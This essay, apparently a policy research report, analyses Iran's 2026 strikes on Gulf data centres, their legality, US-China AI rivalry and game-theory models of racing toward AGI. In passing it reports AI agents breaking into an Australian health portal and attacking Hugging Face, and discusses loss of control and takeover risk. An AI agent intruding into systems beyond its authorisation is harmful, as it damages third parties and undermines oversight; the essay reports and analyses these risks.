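A government's use of the word "debris" is weak evidence of what caused the damage. Gulf governments often blame damage on debris from drones they have shot down, according to a Reuters investigation reproduced in MarineLink's *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure*. But Amazon, which had no air defences of its own to credit, also described the Bahraini strike as a near miss.

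The case for intent is stronger in the UAE. Two accidental direct hits on separate Amazon sites would be a remarkable coincidence, and Reuters found that Iran's attacks on Gulf infrastructure were generally precise. RUSI thinks it "highly likely" that Iran chose the Emirati sites deliberately. It adds that a junior commander may have made the decision, though it thinks this hardly matters strategically. It does matter for MAIM, because its supporters want governments to send each other careful signals through limited attacks, and a government can't do that if its rivals don't know who ordered a strike.

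The military value of the sites is unknown. The Pentagon uses Amazon's cloud, and the American military reportedly ran Claude on it during the war, but a cloud customer's work may run thousands of miles from the fighting. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, says in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that AWS keeps classified and sensitive American government work in the United States, though contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. Amazon did not say what the three sites hosted. Its earlier publicity suggests that Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data to the AWS region there.

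RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings, and sees the strikes mainly as a message. The strikes could also scare investors away from the Gulf, use up air defence missiles and make the war felt by people whose bank cards had stopped working. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more weight on Washington's decision to use Gulf data centres for military purposes. That decision may explain how Iran justified the attacks, but there is no public evidence that the damaged sites were used for military purposes.

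### When a commercial data centre is a lawful target

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but most governments accept that its basic rules on targeting bind every state as customary law.

An attacker may aim only at a military objective. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A commercial data centre can therefore become a military objective if an army runs targeting software there, even if banks rent most of the machines. It does not become one merely because its owner is American or sells software to the Pentagon from another building. If there is doubt about a normally civilian building, the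 protocol requires the attacker to presume it is civilian.

Scaring investors does not count as a military advantage under this rule. The United States interprets the rule more broadly than most countries and claims a right to attack economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as the oil that Islamic State sold. Iran could make the same argument, but it would still have to show that a data centre serving Emirati banks helped sustain the American war effort.

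The protocol forbids disproportionate attacks, even on military objectives. An attack is disproportionate if it is likely to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. RUSI writes that the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm, which is a simpler and somewhat stricter test. Wrecked servers clearly count as civilian harm, as would deaths that the attacker could have foreseen, for instance from a hospital losing its records. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data count as damage to civilian property.

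Cloud computing makes proportionality harder to satisfy. Suppose Iran knew that a site hosted both a military intelligence program and a local bank's records. The armed forces could probably restart their program in another region within hours, so the attack would gain little. But the bank could lose its records permanently if it kept the only copy in that building.

The attacker must also do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances allow. Iran therefore had to investigate what the site did before attacking it, whereas Fars explained the attack as a way to find out. Naming 18 companies in a statement doesn't meet the requirement either, since each company has many buildings with different uses.

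The Iranian news agency Mehr argues that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims loses its civilian immunity. This is roughly right if the military use is real and destroying the site would bring a definite military advantage, but the argument omits the requirements of proportionality and precaution. On the public evidence, Iran has not shown that the Amazon sites were military objectives. A firm legal judgement would also depend on what Iranian commanders knew at the time. Whether Iran had any right to use force on Emirati or Bahraini territory is a separate question. RUSI notes that the United States and Israel also attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran, but one side's violations do not release the other from these rules.

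### What the strikes say about a war over AI

The strikes show that a state with drones costing tens of thousands of dollars each can put a large commercial data centre out of action for months. It may not have to hit the servers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, told the Financial Times that destroying some of the chillers, the machines that cool the building, can take a site fully offline.

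A site for training AI may be even more vulnerable. Vogt and Kollars write that each rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary rack, so it would overheat sooner without cooling. Amazon's customers could move to other regions, but a developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 chips might find no spare cluster of that size. It could resume training later if it had saved a copy of the model elsewhere.

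The strikes are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so attacking a data centre added little to its risk of war. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was not competing to build AGI. The data centres were cloud sites in third countries, not in the United States. Iranian officials spoke of retaliation, the sites' military use and economic pain. Iran also attacked ports, airports, a gas plant and an oil pipeline, and Reuters counted attacks on at least 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf. Iran seems to have treated data centres as another expensive target that its enemies and their friends could not easily defend.

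Some of Iran's later threats did concern AI. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. But Iran was threatening to retaliate for being bombed, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable an AI project because the project itself is dangerous. Iran's threat didn't prevent the United States from resuming its strikes in July. That is only weak evidence against MAIM, since nobody in Washington believed that losing Stargate UAE would decide the country's future.

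Winter-Levy expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East. This is plausible for countries already at war, especially if their armies come to depend on commercial AI. But this doesn't mean that China would bomb a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

### How builders and governments have responded

Before the war, data centre operators mostly worried about intruders, so they relied on guards, fences and cameras, which cannot stop a drone. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue that governments should spread data centres out, treat them as critical infrastructure and stop thinking of their protection as only a matter of cybersecurity. RUSI adds that most governments don't know which essential services depend on which data centres, so they could not easily decide what to defend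 first.

The UAE, which has the most ambitious plans, had intended to build a five-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the design, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, near an air base that hosts American troops, with some added protection. The rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling, and might put the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

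Spreading data centres across more sites limits the damage from any one strike. If the UAE divided five gigawatts equally among ten sites, losing one would mean losing half a gigawatt. But it would have ten places to defend, and a Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars, far more than the drone it might have to shoot down. Dispersed sites are also better suited to running models than to training them.

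Moving military data into separate buildings would also have a legal benefit. An enemy could more easily tell military sites from civilian ones, and would have less excuse for hitting a bank's servers. But the military sites would become clearer targets, which is presumably why officials want to put them under a mountain.

The strikes have not driven builders away so far. Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite sharply higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Iran is still trying to deter builders. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds in the region to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies he accused of helping Iran's enemies.

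The new defences also complicate the argument over MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that rivals would read heavy fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. Since the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026, a government that buries its own data centres or surrounds them with interceptors has a more ordinary reason to do so. This makes fortification a less alarming signal, but it also makes a real bid for dominance easier to hide.

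## What the United States and China are doing

What Washington and Beijing pay for, and what they give up to get it, is better evidence of whether they expect AI to decide a war between them. The Gulf strikes provide little evidence of this, and politicians' talk of winning the AI race is too vague to settle the question.

### What each view predicts

A government preparing for a decisive military contest should behave differently from one that mainly wants its economy to come out ahead.

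| | Decisive military contest | Economic rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Reach AGI before the rival | Get more firms and people to use AI |
| Chips | Keep them from the rival, whatever the lost sales | Sell them widely |
| Best models | Guard them as military secrets | Sell them, or give them away to win users |
| Computing power | Concentrate it in one or two projects | Let many companies compete for it |

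Much of what the two countries do is consistent with both military and economic rivalry. A government concerned with either would build data centres, train engineers, try to make its own chips and spy on foreign laboratories. Its armed forces would buy AI in either case, as they buy trucks and radios. The informative actions are sacrifices that make sense in only one kind of rivalry, such as turning away a customer or letting a rival download the country's best model.

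### Who is spending what

The largest sums come from four American companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The Financial Times added up the plans they gave investors after the first quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported the total. The defence figure is the Pentagon's budget request, and the Chinese figure is a reported plan.

| | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
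| Capital expenditure of the four companies | about $725 billion | 2026 | $725 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| China's reported data-centre programme | about 2 trillion yuan (roughly $290 billion) | five years | roughly $58 billion |

The four companies therefore plan to spend about 54 times what the Pentagon requested for autonomy, and about 12 times the yearly average of the Chinese programme. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

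These ratios are easy to misread. The companies' capital expenditure includes all their buildings and equipment, such as Amazon's warehouses, in many countries, but excludes researchers' salaries. Most of the Pentagon's request is for drones, and the total includes their airframes and engines as well as their software. The Pentagon also rents computing power and buys access to commercial models, and this spending may appear elsewhere in its budget.

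The Chinese programme also covers only part of China's total spending. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, and some of that may overlap with the national programme. Converting yuan into dollars at the market rate understates what the money buys in China, where construction is cheaper. But it may overstate the computing power China gets if its companies have to use slower chips.

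Counting chips avoids some of these problems. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The American chips are also faster on average, so the gap in computing power would be wider than three to one. But the Chinese total included 1.9 million chips that Nvidia was expected to make specially for China in 2024 and 2025, and Washington stopped those sales for several months in 2025. The total also left out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rented abroad.

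Harithas thinks the total number of chips in each country matters less than whether China can gather enough in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American laboratories. The largest American training clusters had 100,000 chips when he wrote. He believed China could already assemble that many, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions, and he doubts China could reach that number by combining smuggled chips, less powerful versions made for export and chips made in China.

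The spending figures mostly show that private investors, rather than the Pentagon, are paying for the American build-up. This supports the view that the race is an economic rivalry, since investors want profits. But several of the companies they fund hope to profit by building AGI, so commercial spending could make a country the first to reach AGI even if its government never planned a military race.

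### Selling chips and withholding them

Chip policy is the best test of American intentions, because American companies lose a sale for every chip kept from China. Since October 2022 Washington has barred Nvidia's best chips from China, and Nvidia has designed slower ones to comply. In December 2025 Trump changed course and said China could buy the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell there before. The United States would take 25% of the value of the sales.

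The Commerce Department set out the conditions in January 2026. It reviews each application separately and limits the volume going to China to half of what American customers buy. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The tariff applies when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, stop in the United States for testing on the way to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned from sale to China.

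The fee is hard to reconcile with the belief that these chips could decide a war. If China bought 100,000 H200s at $30,000 each, enough for a cluster as large as the biggest in Harithas's estimate, it would pay $3 billion. The American government would receive $750 million of that for allowing the sale, less than a thousandth of its annual defence budget. Amodei, who believes that chips may decide the balance of power, compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, reply that Chinese developers who rely on American chips are less likely to buy from Huawei, whose chips would otherwise improve faster.

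Yet very few chips have gone to China. An official statement in July 2026 described shipments so far as minimal. Alvin Graylin notes in his Asia Society article that Beijing required companies to seek approval before buying H200s, and that remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested none had been sold by then. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese buyers were holding back while the country tried to build its own chips, though he said it was "probably many years behind".

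Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips counts against the idea that China is racing to build AGI. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the others would buy every fast chip it could get and worry about its own chip industry later. But a government preparing for a long military rivalry might also refuse to depend on an enemy that could cut off supplies at any time. Low sales may also partly reflect Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in data centres outside China.

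On 16 November Washington moved to stop that. The new rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule fits the military view better than the H200 decision does, because it gives up foreign sales to keep computing power from China. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones in those five countries.

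American officials disagree about how tightly to restrict chip sales to China. Bessent had complained that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Trump reportedly put off tougher limits before his trip, and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He also suggested selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. That would keep China about a generation behind while Nvidia kept earning money there, which is a sensible policy if a lead is valuable but has to be weighed against other goals.

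A few days later Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, he called the export of advanced chips destructive because it had helped other countries catch up, and admitted that he had not yet discussed the ban with his advisers. The ban would be nearly the opposite of his administration's plan to have the world run on American technology. A remark at a press conference is weak evidence of policy, but this one makes it harder to say that the White House has one settled theory of AI.

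### What China is trying to build

In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes lists ways the United States might stop a Chinese AGI project, and also asks whether such a project exists. He considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never become one.

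The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council published in August 2025, is the clearest statement of Beijing's aims for AI. It calls for AI in scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services and government, and for more international cooperation. Its targets are for more than 70% of the relevant parts of the economy and society to use AI agents and other new intelligent products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Ding's theory of diffusion supports this focus on adoption. It is much less clear how officials will measure adoption, and a ministry that chooses its own definition could report 70% almost regardless of actual use.

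China also appears to be interested in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to it. The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the Politburo may have meant something less ambitious than American companies do. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has talked about building superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long said that his company's goal is AGI. A Chinese company could therefore reach AGI before the government makes it a national aim.

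Harithas writes about export controls as part of a contest for AGI. He says American planners think the first country to reach it "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". Reasoning as a Chinese planner, he expects Beijing to gather its chips into a few huge clusters and hide them, perhaps at aluminium smelters, where a large electricity bill would attract no attention. He warns that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance one or two years late.

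Graylin, by contrast, describes Chinese laboratories that compete hard with one another for customers and make money in different ways. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Z.AI earns more than 60% from installing models on its clients' own computers. According to Graylin, Beijing knew as little as Washington did about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025. The state can still intervene, and it has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. This slows their work at the frontier, a delay that a country racing to be first would be unlikely to accept.

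The way Chinese companies release their models is even better evidence. Many publish the weights, so American companies and the Pentagon can download and study the same files as Chinese users. Graylin attributes this to commercial motives, with Alibaba hoping to sell more cloud computing and DeepSeek wanting to attract researchers. But Beijing could have stopped them and generally has not, which suggests it does not regard today's models as decisive military secrets. It might view a much more capable model differently.

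Harithas predicts that nobody would see the hidden clusters, so the lack of sightings neither refutes nor supports his scenario. A secret project would still need large numbers of chips and engineers, and shortages elsewhere might reveal it. The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants widespread adoption and independence from American suppliers, while private companies pursue AGI at their own pace.

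Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares, such as better factories and hospitals. The contrast is too simple, because American companies also sell everyday AI and several Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. The analogy also assumes that no country could build superintelligence alone, but people who fear a decisive lead do so because they think one country could.

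### What the armed forces are buying

China's interest in adoption extends to its military. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. They estimated that it was spending $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI. Figures for American spending at about that time range from $800 million to $5 billion, which is too wide a range to show which side was spending more.

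A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the companies that won repeat business were younger firms that also serve civilian customers, rather than traditional state arms makers. The Chinese military has also asked suppliers for software to combine data from sensors, control drones and help commanders decide faster. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said the Chinese military hopes to gain an advantage by acting before its enemies can.

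These documents show that China is serious about military AI, but most of the projects in them are tools for an ordinary army. They are not evidence that China expects AGI to win a war. Public notices probably leave out the most sensitive work, and the number of contracts is a poor guide to how much money is involved or whether the products work.

The American armed forces are buying much the same things. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Such a command would be useful with or without AGI.

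Graylin points out that even the United States has trouble getting its best models to its soldiers. A model can need more than 12 months of checks before the Pentagon allows it to handle secret information. He cites reports that the military planned its operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old by then. If that is right, the software was further behind the American frontier than the average Chinese model is. Hegseth has ordered the military to field new models within 30 days to close this gap. Until he succeeds, faster approvals may help the Pentagon more than adding a few months to the American laboratories' lead.

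### Talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Taiwan's United Daily News counts the September talks as the first round of a formal dialogue.

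The leaders confirmed the arrangement in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026". They also differed over what to call the technology. Trump had renamed it "super intelligence" and claimed that Xi liked the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI".

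The channel is for incidents like the one in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese power station, Beijing might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. A channel would let Washington explain quickly. But an attacker would also claim it was an accident, so Washington would need evidence, such as the agent's logs, which a company or spy agency may not want to share.

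Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents before it could pass that information on. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify, and appoint technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account linked to state television, wanted the November talks to settle similar details, including reporting deadlines and the consequences for a country that failed to report.

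Progress since then has been uneven. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

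If both governments meant it, this would go well beyond the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions it. In his remarks published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not refer to armed forces. Nobody has defined a "major" action. A drone that finishes its flight after losing its signal might not count, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice might satisfy the wording without exercising much control.

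Bessent treats the agreement and the race as separate matters. "We must stay ahead," he said, because any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and American laboratories were the best defence. The claim about Chinese models is untrue, since hackers had used the American model Claude and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", but his stated limit on safety rules was economic. He told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" rules as long as they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

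The talks are consistent with both views of the rivalry, because even enemies want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while they were adding nuclear weapons. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead, and considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Refusing a treaty would be stronger evidence of a military race if the two countries could verify compliance with one.

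It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 24 November an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, and United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. The Shenzhen summit between Trump and Xi does not show that it did, because the dialogue was meant for officials who could work out the details. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that frequent summits are valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. In late November the incident channel had no published definition of an incident.

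## Whether a military threat justifies racing

Even if people are right to fear Chinese military AI, it doesn't follow that the United States should race. Racing might push China to race too, or hurry developers into building something they can't control. Racing makes sense only if it leaves the United States safer than the alternatives would, and that depends on how China responds.

### The security dilemma

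Imagine that the Pentagon builds an AI system to find mobile missile launchers, hoping to deter an attack on Taiwan. Chinese planners can't tell whether the system is meant to defend Taiwan or to support a first strike on China, so they add missiles and speed up their own AI project. American officials see this as hostile and expand their system. Both governments wanted only to be safe, but each now faces a more dangerous opponent. Scharre had this kind of spiral in mind when he preferred the term "security dilemma" to "arms race".

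In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help repair a network or break into it. Whether AI makes attacking easier than defending is disputed, and Fearon expects it to favour defenders in conventional war.

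Some rivals are aggressors and others are only frightened. A state should arm against the first kind and reassure the second, but governments often don't know which they face.

### Two games

In a game-theory model of this choice, the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. Higher numbers are better.

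The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

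Swapping the two highest payoffs produces a stag hunt, the game that Graylin uses to describe the rivalry:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country now wants to do whatever the other does. Let *q* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, so holding back is better if *q* is more than one half. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint may still race because neither trusts the other enough.

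The threshold depends on how bad it is to hold back while the other country races. If that meant conquest, and its payoff were −5 instead of 1, the United States would have to be more than 87.5% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

In both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, a country should race if it knows that its rival is racing. So if China is certain to race whatever the United States does, the United States should race whichever game it is in. If a country can be confident that its rival will hold back, it should hold back too in a stag hunt, but still race in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections can provide that confidence in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they help only if someone also punishes cheats.

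### What the fear of losing control changes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that if the winner might lose control of its AI, racing while the other side holds back is not the best outcome for the racer. People who fear a Chinese victory usually assume that it is.

In the essay's model, nothing changes if both countries pause. If one builds superintelligence and keeps control, it gains *W* and its rival loses the same amount. But it has a probability *p* of losing control, in which case both countries lose *D*. Racing alone has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is better than a joint pause only if *p* is less than *W* / (*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The next table uses *W* = 10 and *D* = 90.

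| | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pause alone | −14 | −26 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5% and a stag hunt at 20%. At 20%, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause too.

The essay answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence cannot work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build bombs and leave them unused, but on the pessimists' view, building AGI is itself the dangerous act. A country that has given up AGI can't retaliate if its rival builds it in secret. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In the essay's model, that is true only if the harm from a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning, and most people would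 think human extinction much worse than that.

Ash's argument about secret cheating is stronger. In this model, the harm from losing the race doesn't affect whether the game is a stag hunt, but it raises how confident a country must be that its rival will also pause before it can safely do so itself. Leaders may also disagree about *p*, and one overconfident government is enough to start a race. If American leaders put *p* at 2%, they will race whatever China does. Chinese leaders who put it at 20% will then have to race as well, because pausing alone is the worst outcome for them.

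According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Their estimates would make a stag hunt plausible, but Trump and Xi would be the ones to make a treaty, and neither has published an estimate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to support the idea that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

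### RAND's two models

In late 2025 three RAND researchers published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which has a similar model but a different idea of restraint. Two identical countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by neglecting safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first. The first country receives *A* and the second receives *B*, the value of using AGI after the other has built it. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

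The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating, multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. If *c* is larger than this product, both countries do best when both keep to the baseline pace, as in a stag hunt.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25, so that the left side is 20.

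| | Added danger *c* = 10 | Added danger *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Keep to the baseline alone | 30 | 10 |

In the first column, a country gains by accelerating whatever its rival does. In the second, it should keep to the baseline if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. Despite its title, the study does not show that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody knows the true values.

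In RAND's model, unlike the essay's, a heavier defeat can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser faced subjugation and *B* were −100, the left side would rise to 50 and exceed even the larger danger of 30. The models differ because nobody builds superintelligence during the essay's joint pause, so nobody loses, whereas someone still wins at RAND's baseline pace. An agreement to slow down may be easier to reach than an agreement to stop, but it leaves each side more tempted to cheat.

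Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. This can make cooperation easier, because both countries enjoy the ordinary benefits of steady progress in the meantime and each can punish the other for cheating by accelerating permanently. But these benefits shrink as AGI gets closer, so cooperation would be hardest to sustain when it mattered most. AGI takes 100 rounds to arrive on average if its chance is 1% in each round, but only two if the chance is 50%.

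The three researchers acknowledge that real countries differ and may disagree about the risks. One such difference is China's emphasis on adoption. A government that expects to benefit mainly from spreading AI through its economy has less to gain from being first, so its *A* − *B* is smaller and it has less reason to accelerate.

Root's model of June 2026 also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but a more pessimistic one, in which the alternative to cooperation is sabotage. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, yet each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Repeated play, which could help in the earlier model, makes the rivalry worse in this one. So do "wonder weapons" (sudden breakthroughs that upset the military balance) and the option of striking first. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds dangers that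 accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. In both studies, the case for restraint depends on the size of a shared danger that neither study can measure.

### The Manhattan Trap

Racing might be unwise even if superintelligence would win wars. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions, which are supposed to justify a race, imply three dangers.

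The first is an attack by a nuclear-armed rival that fears losing its deterrent. The racing country could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they might win the race. A project so large is unlikely to stay secret, and rivals who think they might win are close enough that the racing country's victory is far from certain.

The second danger is losing control of the AI system. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to the country that built it. Rivals could catch up if progress were gradual, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, which would give developers the least time to learn how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

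The third is the concentration of power at home, because whoever controlled such a system could also overpower courts, legislatures and political opponents. If the United States raced in secret to protect democracy, it might end up with a small group of officials or executives who no longer needed voters' support to hold power.

A country has to escape all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of escaping each one, and the dangers were independent, its chance of escaping all three would be about 51%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They add that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without rushing to build superintelligence.

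The best reply is that they compare racing mainly with joint restraint. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, a United States that stays out still faces the danger of a machine nobody controls, and it also leaves the decisions about safety to Beijing and risks subjugation. An American victory with a 51% chance of avoiding disaster might still be better than that. Their argument is therefore strong only if China can be persuaded to hold back. They also assume that both governments understand what is at stake, which is doubtful if Delaney is right about Chinese scepticism.

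### Brundage and Kreps on speed

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns against haste mainly because of competition between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test them. Brundage thinks competition explains some of this change, though he concedes that better testing methods do too. He expects the same pressure on armed forces, where automated systems might escalate a clash before anyone could use a hotline.

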